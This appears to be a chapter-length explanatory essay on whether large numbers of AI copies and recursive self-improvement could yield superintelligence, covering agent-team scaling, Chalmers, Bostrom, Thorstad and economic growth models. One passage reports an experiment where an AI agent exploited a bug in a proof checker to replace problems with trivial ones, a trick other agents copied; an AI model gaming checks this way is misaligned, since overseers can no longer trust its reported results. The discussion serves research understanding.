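Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence refers to a group of experts working for ten years. If that group had 50,000 members, it would do 500,000 years of work. A hundred million copies of an AI running at human speed would work for the same total time in under two days.

But the copies only have to match a median human, not an expert. Whether a million average researchers would find what one exceptional researcher finds depends on why the discovery is difficult. If it is mostly a matter of luck, having more researchers helps a great deal. Suppose each researcher has an independent one in 100,000 chance of having the right idea. A single researcher will almost certainly miss it, but the chance that at least one of a million has it is 99.995 per cent. If the discovery instead requires keeping more of an argument in mind than any of them can,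 each one's chance is zero, so a million of them will also fail.

Somebody also has to recognise the right idea among the wrong ones. In mathematics a proof checker can do this, so one success in a million attempts is enough. In fields with no such test, a group might vote on the answer. If each member gets a question right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 independent voters will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, that falls to about 2 per cent. Voting therefore makes a group more reliable than its members on questions they can usually answer, and less reliable on hard questions that call for an exceptional mind.

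Both calculations assume that the members make their mistakes independently. Identical copies have had the same training, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. If all 101 voters always gave the same answer, the group would be no more accurate than a single voter.

Frey uses Go programs as an example of systems that seemed far beyond human ability but had a blind spot. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. In 2023, researchers showed that an amateur with modest computing skills could reliably beat the best Go programs by steering them into positions unlike those in their training. Running 10,000 copies of such a program would not help if every copy had the same weakness.

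Genewein and colleagues say that human groups gain mainly from working in parallel and from their members' different specialities. They consider it an open question how far a group of similar language models can gain in the same way. But engineers can make copies differ by giving them different instructions, or by training one as a specialist on many lifetimes of simulated experience and then copying the specialist.

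Fast communication can spread bad ideas as well as good ones. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves, had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly to other agents. But some objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, so the group did not behave like a single mind.

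Despite these problems, Genewein and colleagues think large enough groups of human-level systems would probably be superhuman, at least in the amount of work they could do. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of copies, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. They see the main question as how many kinds of problem such groups could handle. The case for superhuman performance is strong for routine legal work or software testing, but much weaker for a discovery that depends on one difficult insight.

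### How teams of agents scale

A team can work faster than one agent only if the extra members have something to do. In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) simulates this by treating a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only after the steps it depends on are complete. A coordinator starts another agent when one runs out of available steps.

Suppose a task has 100 steps that take an hour each. Four agents can finish it in 25 hours if the steps are independent, but if the steps form a single chain, the task takes 100 hours however many agents there are. The single chain is an extreme case of Amdahl's law.

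Chai judges each simulated run by the share of steps completed and by the highest value of any completed step. The first measure suits a team building a web browser, which needs nearly all of its parts. The second suits a search for a new drug, where one excellent candidate matters more than many mediocre ones.

Real teams also lose effort to duplication and coordination. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) summarises an analysis by Ord that measures an agent's work in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each member therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team, working in parallel, could in theory finish in about half the time.

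Economists have found similar losses in groups of people, and describe them with a "stepping on toes" parameter, λ (lambda). Multiplying the number of agents by *n* is worth as much as giving a single agent *n*^λ times as many tokens. If λ were 1, nothing would be lost, and if it were 0, extra agents would be useless. Ord's estimate is that ten times as many agents are worth three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. If the same rate of loss continued in much larger teams, the results would be:

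| Number of agents | Equivalent to one agent with this many times the tokens |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 to 5 |
| 100 | 9 to 25 |
| 10,000 | 81 to 625 |
| 100 million | 6,600 to 390,000 |

By this estimate, 100 million copies would still be very powerful, but far less than 100 million times as powerful as one copy.

*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) is more pessimistic. Naam accepts that adding agents makes work faster, but argues that it does much less to help a team solve harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, but admits that the data are limited.

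The best-known large team of AI agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof, on a question that had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced the proof and a version that a computer can check on 8 September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, which is roughly a century of work for one agent.

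By Ord's estimate, a single agent would have needed 81 to 625 times as long as the team, or between ten months and just over six years, rather than the whole century. The team would have finished in under four days but used 16 to 123 times as many tokens as the single agent. Nobody has shown that the estimate holds for 10,000 agents, so these figures are only an illustration. A single agent might also have got stuck, since Genewein and colleagues report that giving one of today's models more and more computing power for the same problem soon stops helping.

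The proof counts against the idea that large teams are good only for easy work. But it doesn't show how much team size contributed, because OpenAI also used a new internal model. To find out, researchers would have to give the same problem to teams of 1, 100 and 10,000 agents that all use the same model.

Better organisation can reduce the losses. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes how an older and a newer kind of agent team each built SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch. Lin, who works on the coding tool Cursor, reports that the better-coordinated team produced work of similar quality at a fraction of the cost. λ is therefore not a fixed property of AI agents. Genewein and colleagues expect AI groups to have some natural advantages in coordination. For example, an AI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee, whereas a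 human one needs layers of managers.

### People who use AGI themselves

Frey raises an objection that applies however many copies there are. To make people unnecessary, AGI would have to outperform people who are using AGI, not just people working without it. He thinks this is unlikely as long as people and machines have different blind spots, because the two together will do better than either alone.

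A weak partner can be useful. Suppose a machine misses one flaw in 100 when it checks an aircraft design, and an engineer misses 30 in 100. If their mistakes are independent, only about three flaws in 1,000 will get past both.

But if people may use any tool, the comparison stops making sense, because one of the tools could be a superintelligence. Similarly, a crane is stronger than a person, even though a person with a crane can lift as much as the crane can. Genewein and colleagues therefore limit their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010. The year is somewhat arbitrary, but some limit is necessary.

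Frey's comparison is still the right one for deciding whether people will have anything to contribute. It resembles the higher bar for superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues considered, at which human help makes virtually no difference. They rejected that bar partly because it might suggest that people were obsolete, even though a superintelligence would still need people to use it and judge which results were worthwhile.

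A system can therefore be superintelligent and still benefit from human help. Its speed partly determines how long that help remains useful. For a machine that thinks 100 times as fast as a person, waiting an hour for an engineer's opinion would be like a person waiting about four days. A second AI system with different training might catch many of the flaws the engineer would find, in under a minute.

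## How recursive self-improvement works

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which helps build still better AI. Good's version starts with a machine that surpasses everyone at everything, but AI companies already use their models to develop the next ones. As Genewein and colleagues explain, "self" describes only the structure of the loop. The successor can be a separate program, and people can do much of the work.

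### One trip round the loop

Suppose a company wants its next model to make fewer mistakes in long calculations. One trip round the loop might go as follows:

1. The current model proposes a change, such as adding training examples in which somebody finds and corrects an error.
2. It writes the necessary code and tries the change on a small model, which is cheap to train.
3. The company compares the result with a small model that did not have the change. Most proposals fail here, and the company tries the rest on larger models.
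4. Engineers combine the changes that worked and train a full-sized successor.
5. The successor takes over the research and proposes the next changes.

The comparison in step 3 is crucial because the loop improves only what the tests measure. If a test rewards answers that merely look careful, each generation will get better at looking careful. Genewein and colleagues regard this problem as one of the most plausible practical barriers. If the tests don't improve as fast as the models, the loop could stall or make the models worse.

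Some improvements help before a successor model is built. If engineers halve the cost of running the current model, the company can put twice as many copies to work on research the same week.

### Designs, knowledge and division of labour

Genewein and colleagues describe three channels through which AI can improve AI, and compare each with a way in which humans became more capable.

One channel for recursive self-improvement is an AI system's design, which includes the model's code, its training method and the chips it runs on. AlphaEvolve, which combines a language model with search, has found improvements to circuits in production chips. Better chips can run a better language model, which can then propose further improvements. Design changes can be compared to genetic evolution, but human genes change very slowly, whereas engineers can alter an AI system's design at any time. This channel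 could therefore matter much more for AI than it has for people.

AI systems can also improve by accumulating data and knowledge, much as humans do through culture. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search through possible continuations found better ones. AlphaZero then trained the network to suggest the better moves immediately, which made the next search more effective. It became superhuman without any change to its design. Language models may be improving in a similar way when developers let a model work on a problem for a long time and train the next model on its best answers.

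The remaining channel is division of labour. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days farming, even with every physics book available. Specialisation saves effort, which a group can use to support more specialists. AI teams specialise little so far. Their members are usually copies of one general model with different instructions, and most of the gain comes from working in parallel. The agent team that rebuilt SQLite at a fraction of an earlier team's cost shows that better organisation can save a lot. The loop would be complete if such teams used their savings to improve their organisation further.

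### Chalmers's argument from AI to AI++

Chalmers's 2010 argument has three stages. "AI" is a machine of average human intelligence, "AI+" is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" is a superintelligence. Chalmers expects engineers to get from AI to AI+ by extending whatever method produced the first AI. Recursive self-improvement then leads from AI+ to AI++.

This last stage depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. According to the thesis, whenever intelligence increases, skill at designing intelligent machines increases by the same proportion. If so, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer should be able to design one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself.

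Chalmers says the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but it enabled Turing to design a computer, while the average person designs nothing important. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might therefore improve the next machine by much more than 10 per cent.

Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so a sceptic can accept it and still expect progress to get harder. The example also treats intelligence and the ability to design things as the same, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout doesn't fix the argument, because it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything.

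The thesis has to hold for a long time, because even a small shortfall can limit the total growth in intelligence. Steady gains of 10 per cent would compound without limit, but if each gain is nine-tenths of the one before (10 per cent, then 9, then 8.1), the machines never become 2.7 times as intelligent as the original.

### Yudkowsky's self-rewriting system

Yudkowsky described a more direct loop, in which a system rewrites the procedures it thinks with. Suppose somebody asks an AI to find a better way to store and retrieve memories. If the AI's own memory uses the old method, the AI can switch to the new one and become better at solving later problems, including how to improve itself further.

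Yudkowsky compares recursive self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If a £100 bond pays 10 per cent a year, an investor who spends the interest has received £500 after 50 years and still has the original £100, while one who reinvests it has about £11,700. Yudkowsky expects self-rewriting to have an even more extreme effect. He thinks an AI's progress should either stall or accelerate rapidly, because steady growth would require improvements to get harder at almost exactly the right rate.

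Nobody knows how much further improvement a better memory would bring, so Yudkowsky's argument needs an assumption much like Chalmers's. The argument also fits today's AI poorly. A language model's abilities come from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and researchers understand only a little of what those numbers do. A model can suggest a better training program, but somebody then has to pay for another training run.

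Even a system that understood itself completely would face limits. Genewein and colleagues discuss Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that some true statements have no proof within a given formal system, so the program could miss useful changes that it cannot prove are improvements.

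### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expresses the speed of improvement as a ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. With 100 units of effort a year and a recalcitrance of 20, intelligence rises by 5 units a year. If effort and recalcitrance both double, intelligence still rises by 5 units a year.

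Bostrom expects effort to grow rapidly once AI systems supply it themselves. Thorstad focuses on why Bostrom thinks recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, will stay low. He accepts that three of the methods Bostrom describes could bring quick gains: simplifying a software copy of a human brain, giving an AI more to read, and giving it better hardware. But he sees no reason for the gains to continue. Humanity already has everything in the Library of Congress, for example, and is not superintelligent.

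Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might be all that is missing, or that AI systems might start to improve quickly once general reasoning drives their progress. Thorstad replies that both are possible, but that Bostrom gives no evidence that either is likely.

Bostrom gets the fastest growth by assuming that recalcitrance, the effort needed per unit of improvement, falls as intelligence rises. Suppose a constant amount of effort doubles a system's ability every 18 months. Going from 2 units to 4 then takes the same effort as going from 1 to 2, so each unit takes half as much. If the AI's contribution to the effort also grows with its intelligence, then according to Thorstad, intelligence in Bostrom's model grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

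Bostrom bases the assumption on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, combined with advances in software. Thorstad thinks this misreads the history. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. The effort also grew. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and companies kept up the pace only by spending far more on research.

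### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad also gives his own reasons to doubt that growth would stay fast enough for an intelligence explosion. He considers the prediction of an explosion an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth usually ends. For example, world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

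Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish near the surface are easy to catch and those that remain are deeper and more cautious. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Thorstad expects AI researchers to have the same difficulty as human ones, because it comes from the ideas that remain and not from who is looking for them.

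Bottlenecks and physical limits could slow the loop too. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous but the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Better hardware requires mines, factories and electricity. The smallest transistors are already about ten times as wide as an atom.

Finally, Thorstad doubts that more computing power brings proportionally more intelligence. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

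That last point depends on how one measures performance. In chess, each 400-point gain in rating multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. People who predict an intelligence explosion have seldom specified which scale matters for designing AI.

### Replies to Thorstad

A commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, points out that progress can speed up even while ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of capability takes twice as much research as the last, but also lets AI do four times as much research a year. Each doubling will then take half as long as the one before. The commenter says the paper allows for this, but one of Thorstad's blog posts about it does not.

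The same commenter thinks the best argument for an explosion does not need a scale of intelligence. If AI keeps making research cheaper, the world could soon have far more research than people could ever do themselves, however intelligent we judge the AI systems to be. The commenter also doesn't find the claim so extraordinary, because some analyses find that world economic growth has accelerated over the long run. However, population once followed a similar curve and later stopped doing so.

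Another commenter asks why growth has to last, since a few days of it might be enough for AI to overtake people. A defender of the paper replies that a short burst would be like population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a complete break in history. The two are discussing different outcomes, since a brief period of growth could produce a machine that surpasses humans, but a machine thousands of times as intelligent would need much more growth.

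Thorstad is right that Chalmers and Bostrom assume growth that they needed to establish, but his own examples are imperfect comparisons for AI. A new drug does not help anyone invent the next one, whereas a better AI system can do some of the research that leads to its successor. The pace of AI progress therefore depends on both how fast research productivity falls and how much research AI systems add. Computer chips are a closer comparison because engineers use computers to design them. Chip companies still had to keep increasing their spending, which supports Thorstad, although computers did much less of the research than an AI researcher would.

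### Whether the loop needs general intelligence

An AI system can improve a training program without being able to learn unrelated subjects such as contract law. Genewein and colleagues say that weak forms of recursive self-improvement are already running in programs that search for better neural-network designs, choose training settings or help design chips. AlphaZero, which could only play board games, improved itself to a superhuman level.

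A system that was good only at AI research could take the loop much further. A large part of this research is programming, mathematics and experiments on computers, and automatic tests can check much of it. Starting the loop may therefore not require general intelligence, and general intelligence at the level of an average person would not be enough.

An AI specialized in AI research would have more trouble than a general one deciding what to improve. To find out whether a successor is better at medicine, somebody has to write a medical test and judge the answers. People could do this for the specialist, but the loop could then go no faster than they work. Superintelligence also requires ability in virtually every domain, so the specialist would eventually have to build a general successor. It could do so if the methods that improve one ability also improve others, as they have to some extent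 in language models.

Research skill, rather than generality, indicates how close an AI system is to recursive self-improvement. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's new staff carry out tasks that others have specified, more experienced staff work out how to reach a goal, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. An AI system could run the self-improvement loop alone only if it could do all three.

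### How much AI research AI does

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged, according to the company. Claude's share of code contributions was more than 90 per cent in September, according to Infobae's October report on a securities filing. Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code themselves.

Anthropic's estimate for research and development as a whole is much lower. Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026 (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work that Claude led. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be poor judges of how much other models contribute, but a consistent bias would distort the estimated share more than the trend. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding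 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan for outside evaluators to monitor such figures.

Claude has also improved at choosing what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. These were choices within a project, which are easier than deciding which projects to start.

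OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every working day of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

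The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, rather than an automated intern, by March 2028.

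### What these shares reveal about the speed of progress

AI's share of the work does not determine how fast the work goes. Imagine three laboratories that each used to do 100 units of research a year, and where AI now does 26 per cent of everything:

| | Work by people | Work by AI | Useful research |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces some of the staff | 74 | 26 | 100 |
| AI adds to what the staff do | 100 | 35 | 135 |
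| AI adds work that turns out to be useless | 100 | 35 | 100 |

Only the second laboratory has sped up. A large share can also be mostly easy work, in which case the hardest tasks still limit the overall speed.

The volume of code can also overstate research progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. That would mean eight times as much research only if every project still needed the same mixture of code and other work, but people write more code for each result when it takes less effort to write. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone have at least doubled what an Anthropic researcher achieves, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

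Doubling the speed at which researchers work does not double the pace of AI progress, because progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic has said that doubling the overall pace would take a productivity gain of roughly 40-fold, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* finds this very implausible and guesses that research staff would need to work only about five times as fast.

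A more direct approach is to measure how quickly the models improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data and about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

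The estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Across all developers, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

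METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. For example, if progress has risen from one unit a year to two, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

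Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's statements have also varied. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible.

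A doubling would be evidence that the loop has begun, which Chalmers and Bostrom could not offer. But Thorstad's objection to the Turing example applies here too, because one year is a single point on the curve. A useful tool can double the pace of research once without raising it further. In a self-sustaining loop, the faster progress would produce better AI researchers, which would raise the pace again. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a Georgetown University research centre, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. Evaluators would have to repeat METR's measurement over several generations of models to distinguish a single doubling from a self-sustaining loop.

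## When self-improvement accelerates and when it slows

Better AI can do more research, but each improvement leaves harder ones to find. Whether a self-improvement loop speeds up or dies away depends on which effect is stronger. Economists have modelled a similar pair of effects since the 1990s, and their equations show how strong each must be for growth to speed up or die away.

### The growth equation

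The simplest model of the loop is:

Amount A gains per year = k × A^p

A is a measure of AI capability or efficiency, k sets the starting speed, and the exponent p determines how much each improvement helps with the next. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the yearly gain, so the percentage growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If p is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the yearly gain, so the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. If p is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as A rises.

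Small differences in p eventually have enormous effects. With k = 1 per year and A starting at 1, the results are:

| Years | A if p = 0.8 | A if p = 1 | A if p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

When p is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before. The first takes 0.65 years, the second 0.56 and the third 0.49. Although there are infinitely many doublings, their times add up to exactly five years. A therefore passes every finite value before then, which mathematicians call a singularity.

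People who use the equation expect it to fail at some point before the singularity, but think it could describe a very large amount of growth first. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on the subject believes a real machine would become infinitely capable.

### Jones's model of research

To find out what p is, one needs a theory of how research produces improvements. Most recent work on AI starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

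Amount A gains per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology.
- L is the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) is the allowance for duplicated work that Ord put between about 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of AI agents. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers achieve only twice as much in a year.
- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth once A has quadrupled.

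If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, the percentage growth rate of technology keeps falling. Jones argues that technology has grown steadily because the number of researchers has kept rising.

AI could change this, because an improvement in AI is also an increase in the number of researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, C, and A measures how efficiently they use it. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The research workforce L is therefore C × A, and Jones's equation becomes:

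Amount A gains per year = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β)

= δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β)

= k × A^(1+λ−β)

The last step combines the constants δ × C^λ into k and adds the two exponents of A. This gives the growth equation again, with **p = 1 + λ − β**.

For example, suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. When A doubles, the larger workforce gets 52 per cent more done (2^0.6 = 1.52), but progress becomes 41 per cent harder (2^0.5 = 1.41). The percentage growth rate rises by about 7 per cent of its previous value, and p is 1.1. If β is 0.7 instead, progress becomes 62 per cent harder, the growth rate falls by about 7 per cent, and p is 0.9.

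Economists usually estimate the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. It is roughly the number of times the technology doubles when total research effort doubles once. Since β is positive, r is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which is also exactly when p is above 1. But r and p can have different values. In the example with a β of 0.5, r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. Confusingly, Ord's paper uses the letter r for the exponent p.

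While r determines whether growth accelerates, λ affects how soon the acceleration becomes noticeable. If r is 1.5 and λ is 0.6, p is 1.2 and the singularity in the table comes after five years. With the same r and a λ of 0.15, p is 1.05 and the singularity comes after 20 years.

### Estimates from past research

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort put into it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional approach. If algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, the returns to research look strong enough to overcome its rising difficulty.

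Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two other economists studied productivity across the American economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent. Over those 66 years, productivity grew about 2.5-fold and research effort more than 25-fold. Bloom and his colleagues' central estimate of r is 0.32, so doubling all the research ever done would raise productivity by only about 25 per cent.

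r can be above 1 even when research productivity is falling. Chip research, one of Thorstad's examples, needed about 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971 to keep up the same pace, which is just over four doublings. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over the same period, which puts r at about 5. A self-improvement loop with returns like these would accelerate.

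Erdil and colleagues also found that the evidence behind the American figure is weak. Research effort and productivity rose so closely together that nearly 70 years of data were only as useful as about three years for telling λ and β apart. The researchers could not rule out that the measured effort had no effect. The estimate of 0.32 is therefore reliable only if one already believes that this measure of research effort drives productivity.

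They then estimated r for five kinds of software:

| Field | Progress | Measure of effort | Estimate of r | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | Efficiency grew 55 per cent a year, 2013–2024 | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | About 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Efficiency doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Efficiency doubled every 11 months, 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
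| Solving logic problems | Efficiency doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | Efficiency doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The range for Stockfish comes from the standard error of 0.15. The ranges for three of the other fields also include values both above and below 1.

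Stockfish has by far the best data, with 255 measurements. Erdil and colleagues looked for the values of λ and β that made these measurements most probable, while allowing for sudden jumps such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network. Simply dividing the growth rates would have given 2.4, almost three times their estimate, which was below 1.

For the other four fields, they had only one overall figure for progress, so they combined it with broad starting assumptions about λ and β. The results also depend on whose work counts as effort. In a young field, the number of people on leading projects may grow much faster than the total number working on the subject, so counting only people on leading projects would make r look lower. If researchers also had more computing power for experiments each year, counting only people would make r look too high.

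### Applying the estimates to AI

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared progress in AI software with growth in the research workforce in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown. If so, r is above 1 in their model, and fully automated AI research would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation would affect the economy, uses an r of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues, but includes roughly a factor of ten of uncertainty in how quickly software improvements get harder to find.

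Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, show how many judgements such a figure requires. They start from the estimate for computer vision and adjust it five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes it possible to train more capable models | 2.8 |
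| Developers improve models after the main training run too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer find easy improvements by moving to larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns will probably get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

The estimated range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, and the probabilities assigned across that range imply about a 58 per cent chance that r starts above 1. The final figure is sensitive to every step. The first adjustment doubles r because small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Without that adjustment, r would be below 1 before the last adjustment.

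Even with an r of 1.2, software progress accelerates slowly. With Davidson and Houlden's middle values, each doubling of software takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before, and r falls as software approaches its limits. Most of the speed comes from a single jump at full automation, which they assume would immediately make software progress about eight times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32. If software now doubles every three months, it would double about every 11 days after the jump.

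A fast transition is therefore possible even if r is below 1. Suppose the first doubling after automation takes 11 days and each later one takes 3.5 per cent longer than the last, which corresponds to a p of 0.95. The loop slows throughout, yet 20 doublings, a millionfold improvement, would take less than 11 months if software could improve that much. If r is slightly above 1 but the initial jump is small, dramatic improvement could take many years.

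Davidson and Houlden's simulations give a 57 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen within one year, and an 18 per cent chance for ten years of progress. They advise readers to take no more than one significant figure seriously. Their model assumes that nobody adds computing power after automation, which makes its estimates conservative, but it also assumes that people never pause the work to check it.

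Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also consider the rest of the economy. Better software can help with research in other fields, such as chip design, and greater economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns, so it could happen even if the software loop were too weak to cause it alone. In a simple simulation that matches trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

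These models describe what would happen after AI takes over all of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strong the loop is already, while people still do much of the work. Its estimate of r is about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort behind them have both been roughly tripling each year.

Whether progress accelerates also depends on how much more productive better AI makes researchers. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate that raising a model's score by one point takes about 15 per cent more efficiency. If r is 1, research effort also has to rise by about 15 per cent for the next point to come as quickly. Progress can therefore accelerate without more people or chips if each new point makes researchers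 more than 15 per cent more productive.

Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, up from almost no measurable gain at the start of that period. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is too little for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is probably too high, but that the effect of each point is growing.

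The comparison with the threshold rests on uncertain estimates. Other estimates of the growth in efficiency range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for all improvements together. If tenfold were right, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough. If AI had only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4 per cent per point, which would fall short of either threshold. Research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless progress has sped up to match, r has fallen.

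### Generation time

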